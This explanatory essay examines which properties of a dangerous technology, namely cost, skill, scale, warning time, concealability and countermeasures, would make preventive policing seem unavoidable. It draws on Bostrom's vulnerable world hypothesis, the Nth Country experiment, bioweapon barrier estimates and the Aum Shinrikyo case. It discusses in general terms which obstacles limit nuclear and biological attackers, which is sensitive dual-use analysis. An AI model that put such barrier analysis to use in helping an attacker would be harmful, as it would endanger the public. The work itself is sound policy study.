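# Which properties of a dangerous technology would make preventive policing seem unavoidable

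## What preventive policing means and why some technologies are said to require it

Preventive policing means watching for people who are preparing an attack and stopping them before they carry it out. All states do a little of it, for instance when detectives break up a bomb plot. Some writers argue that a society would need preventive policing to survive if somebody invented a very destructive weapon that almost anyone could make and use, because rescue and punishment would both come too late.

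The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It concerns technologies that nobody has yet invented, and whether it holds for any particular one depends on how hard the technology is to make, how much a single use destroys, how visible the preparations are, and whether people can protect themselves in some other way.

### Stopping the attacker and other kinds of protection

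Suppose a man plans to release poison gas in a railway station. The state can try to deter him with the threat of prison, which works if he minds going there. It can control materials by making the chemicals hard to buy, which works whatever he wants, provided that something he needs is scarce. It can mount an emergency response with ambulances and antidotes, which works if the harm is slow enough for help to arrive in time. It can also investigate and convict him afterwards, which is most of what ordinary police do about serious crime. Preventive policing differs from all of these because it depends on somebody noticing this particular man after he has made up his mind and reaching him before he opens the canister.

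Preventive policing overlaps with controls on materials. A chemical supplier who reports an odd order is controlling materials and also giving the police a lead. Bostrom recommends several measures in this overlap, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories and a rule that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. These measures involve watching a few workplaces and suppliers, not the whole population.

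The stronger claim also requires much more reliability than police forces now achieve. Bostrom observes that even well-run states do not prevent every murder. Countries survive that rate of failure, but they might not if each failure destroyed a city.

When nobody can identify attackers in advance, preventive policing takes the form of ubiquitous surveillance, the continuous monitoring of nearly everyone. If only a few hundred specialists could build a weapon, the police could watch just those people. They would have to watch everyone if anyone could build it and nothing identified the builder until the work began. Bostrom illustrates this with a society in which every citizen wears a networked camera. He also mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear one, but a state could use this version only if it could draw up the list.

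### People who cannot be deterred

So far, few people have both wanted to cause mass destruction and been able to. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that those who are able may even be less likely to want it, since a person skilled enough to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same skill to people who have the motive but lack the discipline, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". He credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would enable small groups to cause extreme harm. One can share this worry without concluding that everybody needs watching, and Amodei himself wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

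Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them too. He thinks any large population contains some of them, because people's characters and circumstances vary so much. The motives he lists are ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

The list is slightly broader than the definition, because a high enough chance of capture should deter most extortionists, who want to be alive and free to spend the money. The case for preventive policing rests on the people no penalty will stop. There need not be many of them, and the more damage one of them could do, the fewer are needed to make the case.

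### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

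That condition is the present state of the world, and he defines it by three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it "virtually impossible" for an individual or small group on their territory to do something illegal, in particular something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
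- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act to a substantial degree from self-interest, and some belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. He estimates that this share is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and that the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He expects that even people who deeply distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

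The Type-1 vulnerability is the kind of black ball that bears on policing. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's leading example is a nuclear bomb that anybody could assemble from glass, metal and a battery. Ease and destructiveness can make up for each other, so a weapon that is only moderately easy to make still qualifies if one use can kill billions.

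Policing is not the main remedy for Bostrom's other types, because the damage comes from governments, whole populations or a mistake rather than from a hidden attacker. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous harm, as two nuclear rivals would if whichever struck first could escape retaliation. Policing citizens would not help, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse. In Type-2b, many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a far more severe version of global warming. The authorities can deal with polluters after the fact, and it does little harm if a few escape. Type-0 is an accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

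Type-1 cases can also require cooperation between states. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

### How Bostrom arrives at policing

Bostrom arrives at preventive policing, which means intercepting attackers before they act, by ruling out the alternatives. Halting invention everywhere would be unrealistic, and he counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy works only temporarily, because other scientists will make the same discovery. Controlling materials fails when the ingredients are already in every home. Even if the police caught every culprit, deterrence would fail against what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even if it meant their own death or capture. Greater caution in one laboratory does not restrain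 a malicious person elsewhere. Changing people's motives fails because, with some weapons, one remaining attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

His list of specific countermeasures includes nothing that would let people survive an attack, such as a vaccine, an air filter or a shelter. He treats such protection separately, under the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also grants that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford to keep the damage to an acceptable level. But he cautions that protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, and that for some weapons destruction may keep the advantage however far technology advances, though he gives no general argument that it will. The case for policing therefore depends on how well this concern holds for the particular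 weapon, and two people who accept all his definitions can still disagree about every actual example.

The other side of that disagreement trusts decentralized defense, meaning protection that individuals, firms and local bodies can adopt for themselves and that works without a central authority watching people. Its most prominent advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin replies to Bostrom's camera-wearing society that the central authority is often itself the source of the risk. He wants inventors to shift the balance towards defense without giving authorities more power.

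The physicist Michael Nielsen takes a position somewhere between the two in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He points out that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings, so a pathogen that would kill one population may do little harm to another that has immunity. But he allows that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technology exists. His extreme example, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. In a case like that, he would suppress the lines of research that led to it rather than watch everyone.

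### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason in favour of mass surveillance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether surveillance would be desirable overall, taking into account everything relevant, including the help it could give to despots. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter essay for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, gives no verdict either. Many readers still take Bostrom to be recommending mass surveillance. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported a talk of his that way in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019), but the article also included his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue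 for mass surveillance".

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks the question is worth asking even though nobody can answer it yet. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says, roughly, that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Both hypotheses could be true, since a weapon that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would confirm Bostrom's without refuting Nielsen's. Nielsen treats them as regions on a continuum.

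Being ready for any possible weapon is also different from being ready for a particular one. Bostrom's strongest statements about surveillance concern a general ability to cope with whatever dangerous technology is invented, because there could be little warning. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anyone could turn it into a weapon, the state might have only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this carries a risk of tyranny. A state that knows which weapon it faces may get by with much less, and Bostrom accepts that targeted measures give partial protection against a limited set of threats. So even if he is right about general readiness, that does not establish which particular technologies would leave a society no other defense.

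### When policing could work, and when it would be the only thing that did

According to Bostrom, whether police could intercept the attackers depends on how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the actions involved are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from conduct that society does not want to forbid. Police would have many chances to intervene during a year of preparation in a workshop, but almost none during an afternoon at a kitchen sink. If the preparations look like home brewing, the police must either detain many brewers or let some attackers through. Bostrom imagines that a public that had just lost several cities might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

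These questions can also count against policing. If an attack takes minutes to prepare and the preparation looks like everyday life, even watching everyone may not stop it, which would leave society with no defense. For policing to be the only defense, the technology must defeat every other kind of protection, but preparing an attack must be slow and visible enough for someone to step in. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing surveillance technology could plausibly handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range, which implies that it could not handle all of it.

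Five properties of a technology determine whether it seems to require preventive policing. Cost and skill determine how many people could attack. The scale of a single use determines how many attacks a society can tolerate failing to stop. Warning time, the time between the release or launch of an attack and the point when its main harm can no longer be averted, determines whether a response after the launch can still save most of the victims. Concealability determines whether preparations leave traces, and whether those traces appear at a handful of suppliers or only inside private homes. Countermeasures determine how much harm an attack does when nobody has identified the attacker beforehand.

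No single property makes preventive policing seem unavoidable. Kitchen knives are cheap, easy to hide and need no skill, yet no government monitors how people use them at home, because one knife can hurt only a few people. A highly contagious virus is a harder case because a single release could reach millions. Whether preventive policing seems unavoidable then depends on how quickly doctors would notice the outbreak and how well vaccines and filters could limit it.

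## The thought experiment of nuclear weapons anyone could build

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. The bomb of glass, metal and a battery comes from Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, in which he imagines what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He builds the story from real events, so a reader can see where it departs from history and which invented fact each step needs.

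### From Szilard's walk to the police state

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more. In reality, turning that idea into a bomb took plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, Szilard realizes that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass is enough, so anyone who knows the method can build a bomb.

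In the thought experiment, Szilard first tries secrecy. Few other physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. The real Szilard faced the same dilemma when he made much the same request, but a leak in the 1930s would have revealed only a line of research, while in the thought experiment it would reveal how to build a weapon. Bostrom also assumes that the insight is easy enough that any inventive science student could soon reach it. If it had required a once-in-a-century genius, secrecy might have worked for decades.

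Szilard then wins over Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they really did. The real government responded by building the bomb, but the government in the story bans nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories and cannot say why. Physicists who have lost their jobs guess at the reason. Some guess correctly, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. The ban fails because so many people can each break it alone. If a thousand people each had a one-in-200 chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of them published would be above 99 per cent. Bostrom's real precedent is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s although the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. A ban in one country would not bind scientists in other countries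 either. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, but it would have built one without them within another year or two.

The authorities next try confiscation, but no government could do without metal, so they ban glassmaking and seize windowpanes and batteries. Broken glass still lies all over the landscape, and some people have hidden their batteries. Confiscation fails only because Bostrom chose ingredients that are in every house. If the recipe had called for one rare substance, soldiers could have guarded it and the story would have ended there.

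At this stage of the thought experiment, the apocalyptic residual are destroying cities. This step assumes only that such people exist, since everybody has the means. As evidence that people have such motives, Bostrom points to malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled a city's services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The attackers need no common plan, because it is enough if hundreds of them each destroy one city.

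People eventually abandon the cities and stop using electricity and glass. The state punishes possession of forbidden materials, perhaps with execution on the spot, and enforces the ban with paid informers, raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this "the optimistic scenario". In the pessimistic one, countries break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. The knowledge survives, so the danger returns once people can make sheet glass and generators again.

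In Bostrom's story, the surveillance arrives too late to save the cities, and the police mostly look for glass and batteries. So the story gives reasons to think that milder measures would fail, but none to think that preventive policing would succeed. People in the story can protect themselves from the explosion only by moving out of the cities. This helps, since a bomb kills fewer people in the countryside, but it means giving up urban life.

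### Easier and harder versions

Bostrom varies the case to find where the vulnerability begins. With "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and he has no doubt that this would devastate civilization by default. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks this might fall just short of a vulnerability. Most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. With "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team and year of work produce a biological agent that can kill billions if released at a single point. Bostrom counts this as a vulnerability and expects that it would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

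The last two cases differ only in how much harm one success would do. Hundreds of bomb-making teams would have to succeed before the damage approached devastation on Bostrom's definition, but one biological team would be enough. His forecast of a few years rests on the record of Al-Qaeda and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Their record is evidence of what such groups want, but Bostrom stipulates their chance of success by making the task only moderately hard.

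It is harder to learn from comparing very easy nukes with moderately easy ones, because the number of people needed, the building time, the explosive power and the portability all change together. A weapon of a few kilotons that one person could build in a month would fall between the two, and Bostrom gives no rule for classifying it.

Another intermediate case changes only the materials. Suppose that unenriched uranium would produce a nuclear explosion if somebody packed it in builders' explosive. (In reality it would not, because natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction, and separating out the useful remainder takes large plants.) In the imagined case, neither enrichment nor weapon design would be an obstacle. But uranium, unlike glass, is not a household material. Governments could seize the mines, give up nuclear power and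 outlaw private possession of uranium, which would keep the bomb from most lone attackers without surveillance of the population.

Controls on uranium would not keep the weapon from states. North America, the former Soviet Union, China, India and several African countries all have uranium deposits, so almost any determined government could arm itself, and rebels in a civil war might capture a store. A poor country without bombers could send a device into a rival's port by ship, and the victim might never learn who sent it. The main remedy would be an agreement between governments on mines and exports. There would be little margin for error, because anyone who stole uranium would face no further difficult step. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. A mine would have given the cult most of what it needed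 in this variant, whereas in reality it would still have been a very long way from a bomb.

### Why the real bomb is hard

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes an industry to produce. Designing the weapon is a much smaller obstacle, and the United States government once tested how difficult it was.

The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes secret documents, describes the Nth Country Experiment using declassified records. In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory chose the experiment's name because officials wondered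 which countries would get the bomb next. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took about three, part-time, and produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build the device. It would have been too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been about the size of Hiroshima's.

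The design cost little more than a few salaries and some computer time. A report attached to the experiment estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build, in the money of the time, and about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive concludes that access to fissile material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

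Design is still something of a barrier. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Frank also thought that even stolen blueprints would convey much less than people imagined. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the practical skill of making one. On the other hand, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics, advantages that every later attempt would share. They even passed over a simpler type of bomb that they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder one was a more interesting problem.

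The best-known warning came from Ted Taylor, who had designed some of the smallest and most efficient American fission bombs at Los Alamos. McPhee (1974), in *The Curve of Binding Energy*, describes visiting nuclear sites around the United States with Taylor. Most people in the field thought that almost nobody could make a bomb without repeating the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first ones. Taylor thought it would be comparatively easy to steal the material and make a bomb from it, and he expected the growing nuclear power industry to produce hundreds of times as much weapons-grade material as then existed. He told McPhee of a method "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". According to Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, this remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for homemade weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built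 any of them.

Even Taylor's simple method needed plutonium, and he campaigned for better protection of the material. According to the profile *Theodore B. Taylor*, he spent a year pressing within the government for strict safeguards, went public in 1966 when that failed, and later wrote a book on nuclear theft with the lawyer Mason Willrich.

Nearly fifty years after McPhee's book, no terrorist had set off a nuclear explosion. The historian William Ashworth, in Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, attributes this to our having been "very, very lucky". Guards and accounting may also have worked well enough, or fewer people may have tried than Taylor feared. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, but the record is consistent with the view that the main obstacle is getting the material, since plausible designs have been available for decades without leading to a bomb.

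Weapons material could become easier to make. Bostrom would discourage research on separating uranium with lasers because it could let a smaller plant produce the material with less energy, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk. Nielsen thinks it might be very difficult to prevent widespread proliferation if the material were no longer hard to make. He argues that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but a world with thousands of rogue owners could not. He does not think that easily built bombs alone would end humanity. He sees a larger danger that one rogue explosion might draw the major powers into a nuclear war.

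### Cheap energy, expensive bombs

Nielsen calculates that an enormous explosion need not be expensive. A kiloton is a little over 4 trillion joules, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale, is almost 4 million joules. If electricity could be turned into nuclear explosive energy without loss, a kiloton would cost about $50,000. Real weapons cost even less per kiloton because the energy is already in the fuel. Using a published estimate for the B83, a large American thermonuclear bomb, Nielsen gets about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars.

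The first bombs were expensive because the only known way to build them was expensive. Nothing about the energy itself required that expense. In 1933, nobody could have known whether there was an easier way. The difficulty of the bomb was a matter of luck in the sense that the people who went looking did not know what the laws of physics would allow, even though those laws were fixed.

The calculation removes only one reason for thinking easy nukes impossible. Many things that take little energy still have no cheap method. For example, lifting a kilogram into orbit takes only about 50 cents' worth of electricity at the same price, yet after more than sixty years of rocketry it still costs a thousand dollars or more.

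Expert intuition is not a reliable guide either. Besides Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, Nielsen mentions Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Both men underestimated what nuclear physics made possible. But some physicists have also feared dangers that turned out not to exist. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this.

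### Whether such things would already have happened

Bostrom's story describes a weapon with certain properties to examine which protections would remain. It is not evidence that an easily built nuclear bomb, or anything like it, remains to be discovered. Because the story sets ease, materials and destructiveness at their worst all at once, a reader who finds the ending convincing cannot tell from the story alone how much each one contributed. The variants help show this, as does the real bomb, which differs from the fictional one mainly in needing a scarce material and led to a very different outcome.

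Whether any such weapon is possible is a separate question. Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin," as he calls them, that are simple and easy to carry out. An obvious reply is that if there were, somebody or something would have hit on one by now, and nobody would be here to discuss it. People make the same argument about ice-nine, the imaginary form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. If water could do that, it would have done so by chance in the past few billion years.

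Nielsen grants that this is reasonable up to a point, but argues that chance produces very few of the possibilities. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only an infinitesimal fraction have occurred in Earth's history, whereas someone who understands water well can go straight to promising arrangements. Dangerous weapons come from that kind of directed search and hardly ever from accidents. This is also why he worries about artificial intelligence far more capable than people, which could search much faster.

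The reply still has some force against the easiest recipes. People have combined glass, metal and electric current since the nineteenth century, in light bulbs for example, so we would have noticed if almost any arrangement exploded. Bostrom avoids this problem by requiring "a particular arrangement". The reply doesn't rule out a recipe that is hard to stumble on but easy to follow once explained, and such a recipe would spread quickly after its discovery.

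Nielsen also imagines an example meant to obey the real laws of nature, a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. Each grain is thinly coated in magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Then a chemist makes some oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium catches and burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide around it, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands, consuming everything in its path. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, but after that anybody could start such a fire.

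Nielsen says he has made only a few basic checks, not the detailed calculations. He also does not discuss lightning and meteorites, which make intense sparks too and would have had many chances over millions of years to set the planet alight before anyone evolved to study it. The example works only if a natural spark is not enough and the fire needs oxygen that somebody has prepared. If the chemistry does work that way, the planet's inhabitants could learn nothing about their danger from having survived so far.

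Nielsen suggests that mirror bacteria may pose a comparable danger on Earth. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the natural ones. Some scientists think immune defenses would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked and wipe out many species. As far as anybody knows, evolution has never produced one. Researchers had begun work on some of the components, but many of them later joined in publishing a warning and gave the work up.

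## How cost and skill set the number of possible attackers

Bostrom calls his imagined weapons "very easy" or "moderately easy", but a real weapon can be easy in one respect and hard in another. An attacker needs money, written knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment, time and, for some weapons, willing helpers. The young physicists at Livermore found all the written knowledge they needed in the open literature, but they were still far from having a bomb because they had no plutonium.

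An attack's empowered actors are the people who have the means, skill and materials to carry it out. There cannot be more of them than there are people who meet the rarest of these requirements. Suppose ten million people can afford a weapon's equipment but only 500 have the skill to use it. Making the equipment ten times cheaper would add only the skilled people who could not afford it before, perhaps a few dozen. If anyone could learn the skill in a week, the same fall in price would add millions of empowered actors.

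Cost prevents relatively few people from making engineered viruses. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts the cost of equipment at $10,000 to $100,000 and estimates that about 220 million suitable people worldwide could afford it. About 150,000 of them have a doctorate in laboratory biology and 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Righetti estimates that 20 per cent of those with doctorates, 1 per cent of the science and engineering graduates and 0.05 per cent of the rest could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, or roughly 30,000, 200,000 and 100,000 people. These rates are judgements, and the experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed gave answers that differed by several orders of magnitude.

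The time an attack takes further reduces the number of possible attackers. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so 8 per cent of those willing to work for a month would last a year. But on the survey's median answers, science graduates who would keep going for a year or more account for 63 per cent of that group's chance of success.

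### Skill that written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Abi Olvera, who interviewed biologists with decades of laboratory experience, describes it in *Tacit Knowledge*. A protocol may call for handling a sample gently, but how gently depends on the substance, the volume and the instrument. A novice who gets it wrong ruins the sample without learning why. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy likens laboratory work to a trade learned almost by apprenticeship.

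If Olvera's interviewees are right, the spread of published instructions has added few attackers, because a lack of instructions was never what stopped people. Righetti found much less agreement among experts. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Sceptics about tacit knowledge point out that many standard examples of it date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that procedures have become simpler since. One reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that most of the steps need only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry.

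Righetti concludes that non-experts could acquire the skill, but with difficulty. Olvera also expects the barrier to weaken, since general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually do the work that now requires manual skill.

### How many steps have to succeed

An attacker who is fairly good at every step of an attack may still fail if there are enough steps. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model this in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020) as a risk chain, in which an actor must complete every step between intention and a biological event.

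One of the model's two main assumptions is that actors' power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. The other main assumption is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from low to high, with the steepest climb in the middle. If the steps are independent and an actor passes each with probability *s*, the chance of passing all *N* steps is *sᴺ*.

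In a hypothetical case, a thousand amateurs each have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each step, and one government has a nine-in-ten chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected amateur successes | Expected government successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.53 |

Sandberg and Nelson report the same pattern. If an attack happens, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. Where the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. The result is about who would be responsible if an attack happened, not how likely an attack is.

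How much it matters to remove a single barrier depends on the attacker's starting chance of overall success. Because the chances of completing each step multiply, raising somebody's chance on any one step from 10 to 90 per cent makes overall success nine times likelier. That hardly matters when the starting chance is one in a billion, but it matters a good deal when it is one in a hundred. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any one step blocks every attacker. They compared the defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, where removing two slices can do far more than removing either alone.

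Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, estimates that testing an engineered organism under realistic conditions would be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He argues that such an organism could cause a global disaster only if it spread by itself and was new to the people defending against it. Whether it will spread depends mostly on its hosts and surroundings, so its maker would have to test it because nobody can work that out from the design. He thinks only a well-funded programme that meant to do harm could manage this, and he would rather have intelligence agencies look for such programmes than have regulators restrict large numbers of biologists.

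Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he credits with the view that most of the danger comes from the many weak actors. Their stated result is that this holds only when the chain is short, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests. He estimates the difficulty from general reasoning about ecosystems rather than from measurement, and his estimate applies to new organisms. He treats smallpox as an exception, since it is a familiar disease that an attacker could plausibly obtain only by making it. He expects that doctors could probably contain it because they already have vaccines and long experience. Someone who doubts that known diseases are so manageable has less reason to dismiss the danger from small groups.

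Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives two very different estimates of how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists, removed those without the skills, equipment or initiative, and was left with 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many with industry included. Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and ended with 40 to 70. The gap comes mainly from their disagreement about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night. Montague also multiplied his three filters together as if they were unrelated, so his figure would be too low if people with the rarest skill tend to work in the best-equipped laboratories, as seems likely.

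### People who are both able and willing

Bostrom writes that an easily accessible weapon is dangerous when enough of the people able to use it belong to the apocalyptic residual, those whom no penalty deters. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. At one in a million, the world would contain about 8,000 such people. The expected number among 30,000 able biologists would be 0.03, provided skill and motive were unrelated.

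Ability and willingness to attack are probably related, though the direction is unclear. Amodei's point that skilled people have more to lose suggests that they are less likely to attack. Training also takes years, so someone who wanted to commit mass murder at twenty would have to keep wanting it through a doctorate. Righetti nevertheless guesses that biologists with doctorates are about ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt such a weapon in a given year, at 0.3 against 0.03 per million. People may seldom attempt what they believe is beyond them. On Righetti's figures, biologists with doctorates are less than a tenth of the people able to succeed but would make over half of that group's attempts.

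Needing a team further reduces the number of possible attackers, because any recruit may talk. Righetti cites research in which terrorist groups were arrested an average of 370 days after their first preparations, and lone attackers after 1,900 days. In another study, 21 per cent of lone attackers had told somebody details of the plan. If each member of a team of five independently had a one-in-five chance of telling somebody, the chance that at least one would is about two in three.

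Biological attacks are extremely rare, and sources differ on why. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. The rarity of attacks despite these numbers suggests that few skilled people want to carry one out. Olvera adds that even people who want to cause harm usually have better options, since a bomb or a gun is cheaper and easier to control. But *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits, and its author believes that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. jefftk, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, likewise expects different kinds of people to try as the knowledge, talent and resources required decline. The good behaviour of people with doctorates is much weaker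 evidence about people who have never had the ability than about others with doctorates.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of what an attacker needs. Estimates of its wealth range from $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and Righetti reports that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It first tried to use biological agents in 1990, spraying what it hoped was botulinum toxin, without effect. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo's Kameido district and harmed nobody. The strain was harmless, and Olvera describes further mistakes that would probably have made the attack fail even with a dangerous one.

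The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. Using the nerve gas sarin, it killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and injured thousands. Police raided its compounds two days after the Tokyo attack. So a large conspiracy can go undetected, or at least unstopped, for years, however the average group fares.

Aum's failures show that a rich group with general scientific training could not buy the specific experience it lacked, at least in the early 1990s. They are weaker evidence about a determined group today. Laboratory methods have improved, and a successor could read detailed accounts of what Aum did wrong. Aum also had less reason to persist because it could fall back on sarin, whereas a group that specifically wanted a pandemic might keep trying. The reader who questioned Olvera's account of tacit knowledge called Aum's incompetence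 "freakish" and offered the Rajneeshee attack of 1984 as a more typical case. In that attack, followers of an Indian guru in Oregon gave hundreds of people food poisoning to sway a local election. Nobody died, and the attack was far simpler than anything that could start an epidemic.

In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died, still the highest toll of any biological attack in modern American history. The Department of Justice concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, and that he acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the conclusion is right, one employee without a group or a large budget succeeded where Aum's microbiologists had failed, using skills and materials he already had through his job.

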